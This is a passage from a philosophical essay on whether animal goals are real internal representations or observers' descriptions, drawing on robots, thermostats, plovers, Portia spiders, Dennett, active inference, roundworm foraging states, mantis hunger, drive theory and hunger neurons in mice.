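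In the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots on a related principle, with control systems arranged in layers. The lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. All the layers ran at once, and fixed connections determined which could override which. One robot from Brooks's laboratory, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. When Herbert had driven up to a can, its arm began to reach because the wheels had stopped turning, without any signal that a can was there. Its hand closed when something came between its fingers. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks wrote that such a machine is a collection of competing behaviours, and that only an observer attributes a central representation to it.

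A robot might have one reaction that drives it towards light and another that turns it away from anything very close, with the second always overriding the first. In a furnished room, it heads for a lamp, breaks off to go round a chair, and then heads for the lamp again. It switches between coherent patterns of behaviour and seems to return to an interrupted goal. Yet its action at each moment depends only on its present input, and it switches because the chair comes into range and goes out again. This doesn't refute the switching argument, which requires different behaviour in the *same* surroundings, but it shows how easily someone watching an animal from a distance could think that step 1 holds when it does not.

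Step 1 holds if we add a third reaction that overrides the other two when the battery is low and sends the robot to a charger. The robot will now drive to the lamp in the morning and to the charger in the afternoon, even if the room hasn't changed. Its battery charge is an internal state related to an outcome, but the robot is still only a ranked set of reactions. Kim Sterelny has used Brooks's work to consider how far animals could manage with drives alone.

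### The reference signal as a real part

Perceptual control theory, which the engineer William T. Powers and others began to develop in the 1950s, is more favourable to realism. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* explains it with a car's cruise control. When the driver presses a button at 65 miles per hour, the system stores that speed as an electrical reference signal. A sensor measures the current speed, and a comparator subtracts it from the reference. At 70 miles per hour the difference is −5, and the system closes the throttle until the difference is zero. The system doesn't detect hills or headwinds. It keeps the sensed speed at the reference by varying the throttle as much as necessary. The driver can therefore predict when the car will arrive, but not how much fuel it will burn.

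On this theory, a goal is the value of a reference signal. This definition avoids most of the objections to Nagel. A marble has no goal because it has no reference signal. The cruise control has one reference signal and therefore one goal, even when the car is towing too much to reach the set speed. Animals also have reference signals, but theirs originate inside them, so a passenger can ask a taxi driver to slow down but can't set the driver's reference signal directly. Yin likewise argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that organisms are collections of feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs.

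In a car, an engineer can point to the signal. In an animal, the reference signal is a hypothesis, and behaviour that looks like control is weak evidence for it. Suppose that water runs into a bath at a steady rate and drains out in proportion to its depth, *h*. With *a* for the inflow and *b* for the drain, the depth changes at the rate

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=a-bh=b\left(\frac{a}{b}-h\right)$$

The expression on the right also describes a controller that compares the depth with a reference value, *a/b*, and corrects the depth in proportion to the difference. The bath returns to that depth after someone adds or removes a bucket of water, but it contains no sensor, comparator or reference signal.

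An experimenter can tell a system that controls its water level from one that merely settles at a level by disturbing each. If a bath's drain lets water out twice as fast while the tap runs, the water settles at half its former depth. A leaking toilet cistern stays nearly full, because its float opens the valve as the level drops. The height at which the float closes the valve fixes the cistern's target. Perceptual control theory can therefore show that a set point is a real part of a mechanism, but some set points are no more like representations than the contact in the old thermostat.

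### Goals without a part that stands for them

Barandiaran and Rama think that goals are real but that nothing inside the organism needs to encode them. They propose that goals are *transient* attractors in the whole flow of sensing and moving, which involves brain, body and surroundings. An attractor is a state or pattern that a system tends towards from a range of starting points, as the marble tends towards the bottom of the bowl. They illustrate transient attractors with a ball rolling on an elastic blanket, where the ball's own movement keeps changing the slopes. They argue that goals can't simply be attractors, because wherever a system ended up would then count as its goal. No system could fail, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die. Goals also stop attracting once the agent has achieved them.

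Their three requirements cover how such a goal must affect the way an action begins, adapts and ends. Someone who comes across a €50 note bends down in order to pick it up, but was not walking down the street in order to find it, so only the bending meets the first requirement. In their view, the ending is perhaps the most critical part. Success must lead to something else, and failure must have consequences, such as a better attempt, a different strategy or giving up. A washing machine that runs the same programme again and again does not meet this requirement, and neither does a thermostat that calls for heat day after day from a broken boiler.

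Barandiaran and Rama's main example is a mistake that babies make between about 8 and 12 months of age. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the baby finds it. The adult then hides the toy at place B while the baby watches, but after a few seconds the baby searches at A. Barandiaran and Rama say that the baby is pursuing a goal, and that two attractors compete. A motor memory of earlier searches pulls towards A, and a short-term memory of the toy pulls towards B. In related experiments, babies changed course when the box they were heading for moved, and looked up at the people around them after searching in the wrong place.

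However, a short-term memory of a hidden toy is an internal state, and it seems to be about something the baby can't see. The attractor account may explain how a representation competes with a habit, rather than remove the need for a representation. Barandiaran and Rama allow for this, and accept that some researchers will describe an action's link to its possible outcomes as a representation of the future. On their account, a migrating bird can still be drawn towards a breeding ground that climate change has ruined. Like Keijzer, though, they do not explain in detail what keeps the bird on course.

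### The five tests

The table applies the tests to four of these machines, taking the best candidate for a goal state in each.

| Machine and candidate state | Persists | Specific to an outcome | Controls behaviour | Selects new means | Can stand for an absent outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip thermostat: position of the contact | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but only as the latch does |
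| Electronic thermostat: stored number | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but only as the latch does |
| Light-seeking cart: none | No | No | No | No | No |
| Layered robot: low battery charge | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but only as the latch does |

The two thermostats get the same results, so storing a target as a number makes no difference by itself. In both, the state is specific to one outcome, the temperature at the sensor, as the lamp showed. The state also stays as it is when the room is cold, just as the latch stayed at 0 after somebody took the bowls away.

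A predictive thermostat might do better at finding new means. It combines its target with information about how quickly the house warms up, and can arrive at a heating schedule it has never used before. If it also had a heat pump, an electric heater and motorised blinds, it could choose among them according to the weather. These different behaviours would then have the stored target in common, which is close to what Ward requires of a directive representation. Barandiaran and Rama would still say that its goal comes from outside, because a designer or user assigned it and the device does not maintain itself by pursuing it. But their objection is about whose goal it is, and a realist who requires only that an internal state stand for an outcome, and help bring it about by whatever means are available, has little reason to exclude such a thermostat.

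## Plovers and jumping spiders: goals read into behaviour from outside

We can open a thermostat to see how it holds its target, but biologists who watch wild animals can usually observe only their behaviour. Two of the best-known examples of apparently goal-directed behaviour come from the plover, a shorebird that seems to deceive predators, and the jumping spider, which seems to plan its route.

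### A bird that acts injured

Piping plovers nest on open sand in North America. When a predator nears the eggs or chicks, a parent may drag one or both wings along the ground and call raucously, as if injured. A predator that chases the bird ends up further from the nest. Many scientists used to regard the display as a fixed reflex, or as a convulsion caused by conflicting urges to flee and attack, and thought the bird moved in random directions.

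Ristau (1993), in *Cognitive Ethology*, proposes three signs that the display is purposive. The bird should move in a direction that would lead the intruder away, watch whether the intruder is following, and change its behaviour if the intruder is not. To look for these signs, a person walked near the eggs or young, sometimes following a displaying bird and sometimes ignoring it, while an observer filmed.

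Nearly all the displays would have led a follower away from the nest. After noticing the intruder, the birds moved before they started displaying. In all 13 cases where a bird flew to its new position, it landed closer to the intruder, which is odd behaviour for an animal trying to escape. In 44 of 45 cases the bird displayed in front of the intruder, and it often looked back over its shoulder as it went. When the intruder didn't follow, the bird stopped and came back in 17 of 31 cases, and in nine others it kept displaying or displayed more intensely. It never came back when the intruder did follow, though there were only five such cases.

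In another experiment, two differently dressed people took turns walking past a nest at a distance. The birds reacted more strongly to the one who had earlier walked up to the nest and stood over it, usually about twice. Plovers also stayed off the nest longer when a passer-by looked towards the dunes where it lay than when the passer-by looked out to sea, although the direction of the person's head and body also differed between the two cases. Veit (2025), in *Pathological complexity and the function of consciousness in nature part 2*, says the plover work demonstrates that the birds use the display strategically rather than reflexively.

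Ristau concludes that the plovers are trying to lead the intruder away, without suggesting that they are as conscious or as flexible as people sometimes are. The evidence is strong against the display being a random convulsion, but weaker against the plovers following a short list of rules, such as "get in front of the intruder", "display while heading away from the nest" and "go back if the intruder drops behind". A plover that followed these rules would need to keep track of its nest, but it would not need to represent the intruder's departure.

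A plover that achieved the same result by a method outside this routine would be better evidence. In one promising anecdote, a plover that had already lost part of its clutch saw a dog near the water, flew just ahead of it until the dog had followed it into the sea, and then circled back to the nest. It did the same when the dog returned on another day. Killdeer, which are close relatives, fly up into cows' faces, which makes the cows veer away from the eggs. That could be a separate inherited response to an animal that tramples eggs but doesn't eat them.

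### A spider that takes the long way round

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders. They have very sharp eyesight and brains that would fit on a pinhead. They often approach their prey by a detour, losing sight of it along the way.

Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, put *Portia* on a platform from which it could see two raised walkways made of bent rods, with a dead spider hanging at the end of one. To reach it, *Portia* had to climb down, lose sight of the prey and find the pole where the correct walkway began. In some arrangements this meant walking directly away from the prey, or past the start of the wrong walkway. Each spider was new to the task and was tested only once. Many chose neither walkway, but those that chose usually picked the correct one, and the preference was statistically significant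 in five of the six pairs of arrangements. Spiders that took the wrong walkway were more likely to give up, often at the top of the first pole, where they could not see the prey on either route. Tarsitano and Jackson could not explain how these spiders could tell they were on the wrong walkway. They also looked for a simple rule that predicted which detours the spiders attempted, but found none.

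Tarsitano and Richard Andrew then studied how *Portia* scans the scene before it sets off. The spider turns on the spot, fixing its large front eyes on one thing after another. Its gaze kept moving away from the prey along an unbroken walkway, but tended to turn back at a gap. Its gaze therefore settled on the complete route, and the spider then walked towards the part it had looked at most. Two rules seem to be enough to produce this behaviour: keep turning while a horizontal line is in view, and reverse where the line ends. In a later experiment, the spider started from a hole where it could see only part of the apparatus. At first it was as likely to head for a dead end as for the right pole, but it corrected its course on the way.

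The psychologist Louise Barrett took these findings to show that the spiders do not plan. Okasha agrees, and uses *Portia* as a clear case in which explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires would be anthropomorphic and would hinder understanding. The experiment with the hole is weaker evidence than it may seem, because even a person could not plan a route through a mostly hidden apparatus.

Later findings are hard to explain by a rule about horizontal lines alone. Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020), in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, review a 2016 experiment in which the researchers removed the prey once the spider had climbed down. Of the spiders that chose a path, 251 took the one that had led to prey and 15 took the other. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* interprets the same experiment as evidence that the spiders held an action plan in working memory.

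Cross and Jackson, in *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, then tested whether the spider takes a detour only when it has to. They put prey on a platform across water, which *Portia* avoids. A long walkway always led to the platform, and in some trials a short causeway did too. The spider could see everything from the tower where it started, but a wall hid the prey once the spider climbed down. With the causeway in place, 49 of 60 spiders headed straight for it. Without it, 38 of 60 headed for the walkway. When bits of dead leaf replaced the prey, none of 49 spiders used the walkway. Cross and Jackson counted only spiders that went directly to one starting point or the other, so the typical spider may be less decisive than these figures suggest, and only 12 of the 38 completed the walkway. Neither fact explains why the spiders that set off directly so often chose the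 causeway when it was there and the walkway when it was not.

Cross and Jackson think such results don't fit the idea that *Portia* solves detours by simple rules. The results do rule out the possibility that the spider merely reacts to lines in its present view, because it can't see the prey once it leaves the tower. But a rule of following surfaces back from the prey could still explain how the spider picks a route while it is on the tower. Its gaze would run along the causeway when there is one and along the walkway when there isn't. The spider would then have to remember only where to start walking, which would be a memory of the means and need not include the prey.

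Other experiments suggest that *Portia* remembers the prey as well. Cross and colleagues describe one in which a shutter hid a lure for 90 seconds after *Portia* had got ready to attack it, then rose on the same lure or a different one. Fewer spiders attacked if the lure's species or colour had changed, but a change in its orientation made no difference. In another, spiders were less willing to finish a detour if the number of prey had changed from one to two, or from two to three, since they last saw the prey up to 21 minutes earlier. They didn't react to a change from three to four. Hill found in *Orientation by Jumping Spiders of the Genus Phidippus* that another kind of jumping spider heads for intermediate objects on its way to prey but remembers the prey's relative position throughout.

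So Okasha's verdict on *Portia* looks too strong. The spider has an internal state that persists, is fairly specific, and concerns prey it can no longer see. It is less clear whether this state represents a goal. A memory that two spiders were in a particular place is descriptive, and the shutter experiment shows only that *Portia* notices when such a memory no longer matches what it sees. The choice between causeway and walkway is better evidence that the state directs behaviour, but all these experiments changed what the spider saw rather than changing its internal state directly.

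### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we can talk about an animal's goals without waiting for evidence of this kind. To take the intentional stance towards something is to assume that it is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. People do this with a chess program when they expect it to protect its queen, even if they know nothing about its code. Okasha explains that Dennett considered it a mistake to then ask whether the behaviour *really* comes from beliefs and desires. In his view, there is no sharp line between real and "as if" cases, and what matters is whether the stance helps.

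In 1983 Dennett recommended the intentional stance to researchers of animal minds as a source of testable hypotheses. The hypotheses come in orders. A zero-order account of the plover involves no mental states, and the sight of an intruder sets off the display. On a first-order account, the bird wants the intruder to go away from the nest. On a second-order account, it wants the intruder to *believe* that its wing is broken.

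The plover experiments grew out of this scheme and a remark Dennett made at a workshop that birds which feign injury are only performing innate responses. The results fit the first-order account better than the zero-order one. They don't fit the second-order account well, because a bird that returns to an unresponsive intruder walks or flies normally, which shows the intruder that it isn't injured. As Dennett had hoped, the stance was useful for deciding what to vary in the experiments.

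Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, suggests how a description of an animal's goal can explain its behaviour without naming a cause. Suppose a predator is approaching an animal, and a physiologist with superhuman knowledge of the animal's brain can predict its movements almost exactly. The physiologist may predict climbing movements near a tree without being able to say whether the animal will get a firm enough grip to escape. Someone who knows only that the animal wants to escape can predict that it will do something to improve its chances, but not whether it will climb, swim or lie still. According to Bennett, the things an animal does to get food may have no neural feature in common that many of its other activities don't also have, so a purely neurological account would leave out what unites them.

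Bennett adds a rule that we should not credit an animal with a belief involving some concept if a simpler concept picks out the situations in which it behaves that way. For *Portia*, "unbroken horizontal line" is simpler than "route to the prey", so by this rule we should prefer the explanation in terms of lines in the experiments with a gap. Bennett also says that an animal with a goal is in a condition in which it always does whatever it thinks will achieve that goal. A realist could accept this and ask what the condition is.

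### Patterns without matching parts

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett defends a mild kind of realism, though people often call him an instrumentalist. On this view, a set of data contains a real pattern if it can be described more briefly than by listing every item. For example, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible records of the 20 choices between food and water, so it takes 20 bits to single one out. Only 40 of these records have at most one switch, so six bits are enough to single out one of those 40, whether or not anyone ever notices the pattern.

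Dennett's main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. One group of five "on" cells, called a glider, reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. No cell moves, and the rule does not mention gliders, yet a person who sees a glider can predict what many cells will do without working out each one. Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are real in the same way. They are patterns in what people and animals do, and they can support prediction even if no part of the brain corresponds to any one of them. A pattern can be useful despite some errors, so two observers may describe the same animal by different patterns that predict its behaviour about equally well. Dennett denies that there must be a further fact about which description is right.

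This is the strongest version of the case for goals as descriptions, because it explains why the descriptions work. Ristau's hypothesis sums up in a few words where plovers display, which way they go and when they turn back. But the latch robot's 20 choices contain exactly the same pattern as the thirsty animal's, so if a goal is only a pattern in behaviour, we have as much reason to say that the robot wanted water. Dennett could reply that a longer record would separate them, for instance after someone swapped the bowls. It would, but then the goal depends on what the system *would* do, which raises the question of what it is about the animal that makes this true. The pattern also can't have produced the plover's displays and returns, because it consists of them.

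### Goals as a habit of mind

McFarland went much further than Dennett in thinking that natural selection had programmed people with the delusion that they act for goals. Okasha suggests that McFarland held this view because he did not believe in mental representation at all, since he saw no way to reconcile everyday talk of beliefs and desires with neuroscience. The philosopher Paul Churchland took a similar position, known as eliminative materialism. But such talk may be compatible with neuroscience even if McFarland could not see how. If Shea is right about the rat's hippocampus, neuroscientists can say in at least one case what a pattern of firing represents and how the brain uses it.

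Okasha's own projectivist argument is more cautious, and concerns only goals in the endpoint sense. Okasha gives three reasons to doubt that the class of processes said to have them is a natural kind:

1. Biologists outside neuroscience and psychology seldom use the term "goal-directed", whereas they use "function" all the time.
2. The class is very mixed. Learning how a salamander regrows a leg tells us nothing about how a salmon finds its stream.
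3. Psychological studies suggest that from an early age people see purposes where there are none.

A firefly's mating display, a tadpole's metamorphosis and the production of immune cells may therefore have in common only that they look to us like the work of something with an aim. Okasha adds that human actions fit the behavioural definitions rather badly, because people often drop a goal halfway through or change their minds instead of trying another route. Theorists who still count human actions as goal-directed probably do so because of the thoughts behind them.

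This argument is persuasive about the class as a whole, but it doesn't settle individual cases. Our tendency to see faces in clouds is a reason to look twice when we think we see a face, but it doesn't show that people have no faces. Okasha accepts this. He thinks that if inner representations cause much of what people do, they probably cause some of what other animals do too, given evolutionary continuity and the similarity of nervous systems.

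### What a mechanism can refute

We usually detect goals by watching behaviour, but it doesn't follow that goals are only what we detect. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if an evolved program guides it. Nagel objected that nobody can see the program, so our judgements about goals must rest on something else. Okasha replies that this confuses how we tell whether something is goal-directed with what makes it so. Okasha also rejects Mayr's theory, but because genes respond to their surroundings too much to be a fixed set of instructions. The reply to Nagel also applies to the argument that goals must be descriptions because observers attribute them.

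Observers can also be wrong about what produces an animal's behaviour. Two thermostats can behave identically but differ inside, and so could a spider that plans and one that follows lines. Okasha remarks that if real goals differ from perfect imitations, the difference is by definition impossible to test in practice, so research on animals cannot show whether it exists. That is true of research that only watches what animals do, but recording from an animal's brain or changing an internal state directly may reveal a difference that behaviour did not.

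The research on *Portia* is hard to reconcile with the view that goal attributions describe nothing inside the animal. When Barrett and Okasha learned how the spider scans a scene, they concluded that it had not been planning. If "it is planning a route" had only been a summary of the detours, a discovery about scanning could not have shown it to be false, because the detours had not changed. Dennett has a good answer, which is that knowing the mechanism shows us where the summary will fail, as when the spider starts in a hole and heads for a dead end. On that reading, the attribution fails because it predicts badly. However, later experiments gave the attribution new support by showing that the spider retains something after the prey has gone. Both sides treated that as relevant, so they seem to have understood the claim about planning as partly a claim about what was in the spider.

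No purely behavioural test is likely to settle such cases. Okasha thinks the link between behaviour and representation is too indirect for fully explicit criteria. He also finds part of the best-known set of criteria, which the psychologist Anthony Dickinson developed for rats, too demanding.

### The same dispute in mathematical form

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, has led to a parallel argument. A modeller writes an organism's goal as a probability distribution over observations, *P(o)*, which gives high probability to the observations that the organism prefers, such as those of a normal body temperature. Each possible course of action, *π*, then has an expected free energy:

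$$G(\pi)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,P(o)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H[P(o\mid s)]\big]$$

The first term measures how much the observations the modeller expects from that course of action, *Q(o|π)*, differ from the preferred ones. The second measures how ambiguous the observations would be as evidence about the state of the world, *s*. In the model, the organism favours actions with a low *G*.

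Researchers disagree about whether the organism contains anything that corresponds to these distributions. Paweł Gładziejewski, in *Predictive coding and representationalism* (2016), argues that predictive coding, a closely related theory, commits us to representations in the brain, and that these meet Ramsey's Job Description Challenge. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston, in *A tale of two densities* (2020), reject that reading for active inference and hold that an organism enacts its model in how it regulates its interactions with the world. Thomas van Es, in *Living models or life modelled?* (2021), treats the models as scientists' tools.

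An active inference model of a thermostat would have a *P(o)* that peaks at a sensor reading of 20°C. The model would fit a thermostat that uses a metal strip as well as one that uses a stored number, so a good fit between such a model and an animal's behaviour does not show that the animal represents what it prefers.

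## Roundworms, hunger and thirst: switching by bodily drive

A drive is an internal state, such as hunger, that signals a bodily need and makes some behaviours more likely. A robot that heads for its charger when its battery runs low has a similar state but doesn't represent the charger. If animals work the same way, drives could explain much of their switching between behaviours, and the switching argument would seldom establish that they represent a goal. A good animal to start with is a roundworm so small that biologists have mapped its whole nervous system.

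### Roaming and dwelling

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, has 302 nerve cells and eats bacteria. On a lawn of bacteria it alternates between roaming, when it moves fast and seldom turns, and dwelling, when it moves slowly, turns often and stays in a small area. It switches abruptly between the two, even when the food is spread evenly.

Flavell, Pokala and colleagues (2013), in *Serotonin and the neuropeptide PDF initiate and extend opposing behavioral states*, analysed 90-minute films of 350 worms on large, even lawns. Most bouts of roaming were short, averaging 75 seconds, but about 15% belonged to a longer kind that averaged nearly nine minutes. Bouts of dwelling averaged 482 seconds, or about eight minutes, and the probability that one lasted longer than *t* seconds was roughly

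$$P(\text{bout}>t)=e^{-t/482}$$

With this distribution, the chance that a worm will stop dwelling in any ten seconds is about 2%, whether it has just begun or has dwelt for ten minutes. The latch that flipped at random between trials followed the same kind of rule.

Random events can also produce the appearance of a switch where there is none. A worm that has left its food turns often at first and then less and less, and in about half of worms the rate seems to drop suddenly, as if the worm had decided to search further away. Margolis and Gordus (2025), in *A stochastic explanation for observed local-to-global foraging states in Caenorhabditis elegans*, simulated 1,631 worms that turned at random moments, at an average rate that declined smoothly:

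$$r(t)=1.49\,e^{-0.11t}+0.19$$

Here *r* is the number of turns per minute and *t* is the time in minutes. Many of the simulated worms seemed to switch abruptly, but only because random events tend to bunch together. This is a reason for caution about step 2 of the switching argument, which requires distinct, lasting patterns of behaviour. An internal state is still needed, since something in the worm has to decline over time. The result also doesn't explain away roaming and dwelling, because the evidence for them goes well beyond the timing of turns.

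Much of that evidence comes from the chemicals that worms' nerve cells release. Flavell and colleagues tested 57 mutant strains and found that worms without a particular serotonin receptor explored more of the lawn, while worms without the receptor for PDF, a small signalling protein, explored less. They then engineered worms so that light would activate or silence particular cells, or imitate the PDF signal inside those cells.

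| Intervention | Change in behaviour | Engineered worms | Control worms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate serotonin cells | Roaming to dwelling | 70% | 19% |
| Silence serotonin cells | Dwelling to roaming | 24% | 3% |
| Imitate the PDF signal | Dwelling to roaming | 77% | 11% |

A minute of light started a bout of dwelling that lasted about as long as a natural one. Mutant worms that lacked both receptors still roamed and dwelt, but only briefly. Serotonin and PDF therefore seem to prolong the two states rather than create them.

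Ji, Madan and colleagues (2021), in *A neural circuit for flexible control of persistent behavioral states*, investigated what makes the states last. They recorded ten kinds of nerve cell in 17 crawling worms. A statistical model used these recordings to classify the worms as roaming or dwelling with over 95% accuracy. This shows only that the cells' activity contained information about the state. But the activity of one pair of serotonin cells, called NSM, rose about 23 seconds before dwelling began, and activating NSM with light slowed the worms down. NSM suppresses cells that would otherwise suppress it, which helps keep it active. An electronic latch stores a bit in much the same way, with two parts that each turn the other off. In mutants without the PDF receptor, NSM was often active together with a cell that drives forward movement, and the worms often crawled at in-between speeds.

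The worm therefore has a lasting internal state, and researchers can change the worm's behaviour by changing that state. A worm on an even lawn is good evidence for step 4 of the argument, though its input may not be quite constant, because NSM responds to the bacteria the worm swallows.

### What dwelling is about

The dwelling and roaming states both serve feeding. Ben Arous, Laffont and Chatenay (2009), in *Molecular and Sensory Basis of a Food Related Two-State Behavior*, found that the time a worm spends in each state depends on how concentrated and nourishing the bacteria are and on what the worm has eaten before. A worm that has met better bacteria is also more likely to reject mediocre ones, according to the review *C. elegans foraging as a model for understanding the neuronal basis*. But a state can serve feeding without representing food, so these findings don't show that a dwelling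 worm aims to eat the food it has found or that a roaming worm aims to find something better.

The same parts of the mechanism can also produce different outcomes. *PDF-1 neuropeptide signaling modulates a neural circuit for mate-searching behavior* (2012) reports that PDF also drives males to search for a mate. In *Context-dependent serotonin signaling links dietary quality to foraging decisions*, Feng, Marquina-Solis and colleagues (2025) screened 3,983 strains of bacteria, each with one gene missing, and found 22 that worms tended to abandon. Silencing NSM, the pair of cells that keeps worms dwelling on good food, made them less likely to leave poor food. A signal's effect in a worm evidently depends on what else is happening in the circuit.

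The whole pattern of activity might still be more specific than any one cell or chemical, but the simplest description of it is a mode of movement. Roaming means moving fast and seldom turning, and a worm can do this whether or not there are better bacteria beyond the edge of the lawn. Thapliyal, Beets and Glauser (2023), in *Multisite regulation integrates multimodal context in sensory circuits*, describe worms that choose among four such modes according to temperature as well as food, so a mode of searching can serve more than one need. The best candidate for a representation of something absent is whatever remains in a worm after it has met better food. That could be a memory of the food or only a raised threshold for staying.

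Ruth Millikan calls states that both describe the world and direct behaviour, such as the honeybee's dance, pushmi-pullyu representations. Activity in NSM might be one. It occurs when the worm swallows bacteria and it slows the worm, so we could read it as "there is food here" or as "stay here". An animal with such a state can act quickly and with little processing because it doesn't have to combine a belief with a desire, but the information is tied to one response. Even if we count NSM's activity as a representation, its directive part concerns what the worm should do, whereas a goal representation has to stand for the outcome of doing it.

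### A mantis that loses its appetite

Hunger looks more like a goal in an animal that hunts. Pickard, Bertsch and colleagues (2021), in *Internal state effects on behavioral shifts in freely behaving praying mantises*, starved six female mantises for five to seven days and then put each in an arena with four young cockroaches for about seven minutes. The experimenter took away any cockroach a mantis caught, to keep the mantis equally hungry throughout the trial. After each trial the mantis ate one cockroach and rested before hunting again, which gave five levels of feeding, from none to four cockroaches.

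The starved mantises spent 64% of their time watching, turning towards, approaching or otherwise hunting prey. The figure was 57% after one cockroach, 59% after two, 44% after three and 25% after four. The share of time spent approaching prey fell from 9% at first to 1% at the end. Mantises that had eaten two cockroaches watched prey more than the starved ones did but made less effort to reach it.

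All the mantises went through the five levels in the same order on a single day, so tiredness or familiarity with the arena could explain part of the decline. Hunger is the likelier cause, because when Bertsch and colleagues injected mantises with insulin, a hormone that signals feeding, in an earlier experiment, the mantises switched from pursuing prey to waiting for it.

A mantis may pursue a cockroach or ignore the same one at the same distance, depending on how hungry it is, and the pursuit is an orderly sequence of watching, turning, approaching and striking. Yet each step could be a response to what the mantis sees at that moment, with hunger setting how close the prey has to be. Pickard and colleagues also found that starved mantises followed a more stereotyped sequence than well-fed ones. If hunger gave the mantis a goal and the mantis then chose how to reach it, we might have expected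 the hungriest animals to vary their behaviour more, although a standard method may be the best one in a bare arena.

### Drive theory

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull made drives the basis of a general theory of behaviour. A bodily need produces a drive, the drive makes the animal active, and the animal learns to repeat whatever reduces it. The strength of a tendency to act is the product of habit and drive:

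$$E=H\times D$$

Here *H* is how firmly the animal has learned this response to this situation, and *D* is its level of drive. Hull thought that all an animal's needs contribute to the same *D*, so some thirst could make a hungry rat run to food more vigorously. *D* alone therefore fails the test of specificity. Habit and the distinctive sensations that go with each need direct the rat towards food.

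Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, trace a modern theory back to Hull. An animal has a set point for each need, and an action is rewarding to the extent that it brings the animal's state closer to its set points:

$$\text{reward}=\lVert\theta^*-\theta\rVert-\lVert\theta^*-\theta'\rVert$$

In this formula, *θ\** stands for the set points, *θ* for the present state and *θ′* for the state after the action. Suppose an animal is four units short of water and three units short of food. In the simplest version of the theory, its distance from the set points is √(4² + 3²), or 5. A unit of water would reduce the distance by 0.76 and a unit of food by 0.53, so the animal drinks. It is then three units short of each, and food and water are equally rewarding. If it drinks another unit, food becomes more rewarding, and after it eats a unit, the two are equally rewarding again.

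Set points alone therefore produce too much switching. An animal that walked to the stream for one sip, to the bush for one berry and back again would waste most of its day walking. Something has to keep it at one activity for a while. This could be the effort of walking, or a mechanism like the thermostat's dead band or the worm's mutual suppression, and neither requires the animal to represent water. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also acquire set points for things like financial stability. Such a set point would be much closer to an ordinary goal, because it concerns something outside the body.

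The ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed a different model, in which each instinct has its own tank. Motivation flows into the tank like water from a tap. A spring holds a valve shut at the bottom, and a suitable stimulus pulls on the valve like a weight on a string. When the valve opens, the water that runs out represents the behaviour. The fuller the tank, the weaker the stimulus needed to open the valve, which would explain why an animal that hasn't done something for a long time will respond to a poor substitute for the usual stimulus. If the tank is full enough, the valve opens without any stimulus. Lorenz had a tame starling that sometimes went through all the movements of hunting, catching and swallowing flies when there were no flies in the room.

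On Lorenz's model, that starling acts because its tank has overflowed and represents nothing, though an observer might think it was representing an absent fly. The model wrongly predicts that only performing the behaviour empties the tank. Putting food directly into an animal's stomach also reduces how much it eats.

A more general objection is that a drive may be only a new name for the behaviour. If our only evidence that a rat is hungry is that it eats, then saying it eats because it is hungry explains nothing. The psychologist B. F. Skinner raised this objection, and Hull's theory is open to it. Rats will work for saccharin, which is sweet but doesn't nourish them. A follower of Hull can reply that sweetness must reduce some drive, but if the only sign of the reduction is that the rats keep working, no result could count against the theory.

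Neal Miller, a psychologist who had worked with Hull, gave the best answer available at the time. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt solution. The experimenter can then measure how much the rat drinks, how fast it presses a lever for water, or how bitter the water has to be before the rat stops drinking. Linking each of the three causes directly to each of the three effects takes nine laws. If all three causes produce thirst and thirst produces all three effects, six are enough. The claim can also be tested, because the three measures should rise and fall together. In practice they do so only imperfectly. But needing fewer laws would not by itself show that anything in the rat corresponds to thirst, because Dennett could say that any real pattern simplifies description in the same way.

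### Hunger neurons

Neuroscientists have since found neurons whose activity comes close to being a hunger signal. These AgRP neurons, named after the agouti-related peptide they release, lie in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, and become more active when a mouse lacks energy. In 2011 Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson used light to activate the AgRP neurons of mice that had already eaten. The mice began to eat voraciously within minutes, without any training, and ate more when the light excited more of the neurons. The light made them eat rather than drink. In the same year, Michael Krashes and colleagues found that silencing these neurons made hungry mice eat less.

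These experiments answer Skinner's complaint for hunger. Researchers can now identify the state without watching the animal eat, switch it on in a mouse that doesn't need food, and see what happens. This intervention is hard to reconcile with the view that hunger is only an observer's summary of feeding. However, it establishes only that a drive is real, which is a weaker claim than that goals are real.

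Later results complicated the idea that AgRP neurons simply measure the need for food. In 2015 Yiming Chen, Zachary Knight and colleagues recorded from these neurons in hungry mice and found that their activity fell within seconds when the mice detected food, before they had eaten any. It seems odd that the neurons could make an animal eat if their activity falls before the meal begins. But when Chen and colleagues later activated the neurons for a while, stopped, and only then offered food, the mice still ate eagerly for tens of minutes. The neurons must therefore leave some longer-lasting change elsewhere, and whatever holds that change is at least as good a candidate for the mouse's hunger as the neurons themselves.

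Nicholas Betley, Sternson and colleagues tested whether activity in AgRP neurons is unpleasant. Mice learned to avoid places where the experimenters activated these cells, and to prefer flavours paired with silencing them. Hull would have predicted roughly this, since the mice favoured whatever reduced the drive. But Chen and colleagues found conditions in which activating the neurons was rewarding, so relief from discomfort is probably not the whole explanation.

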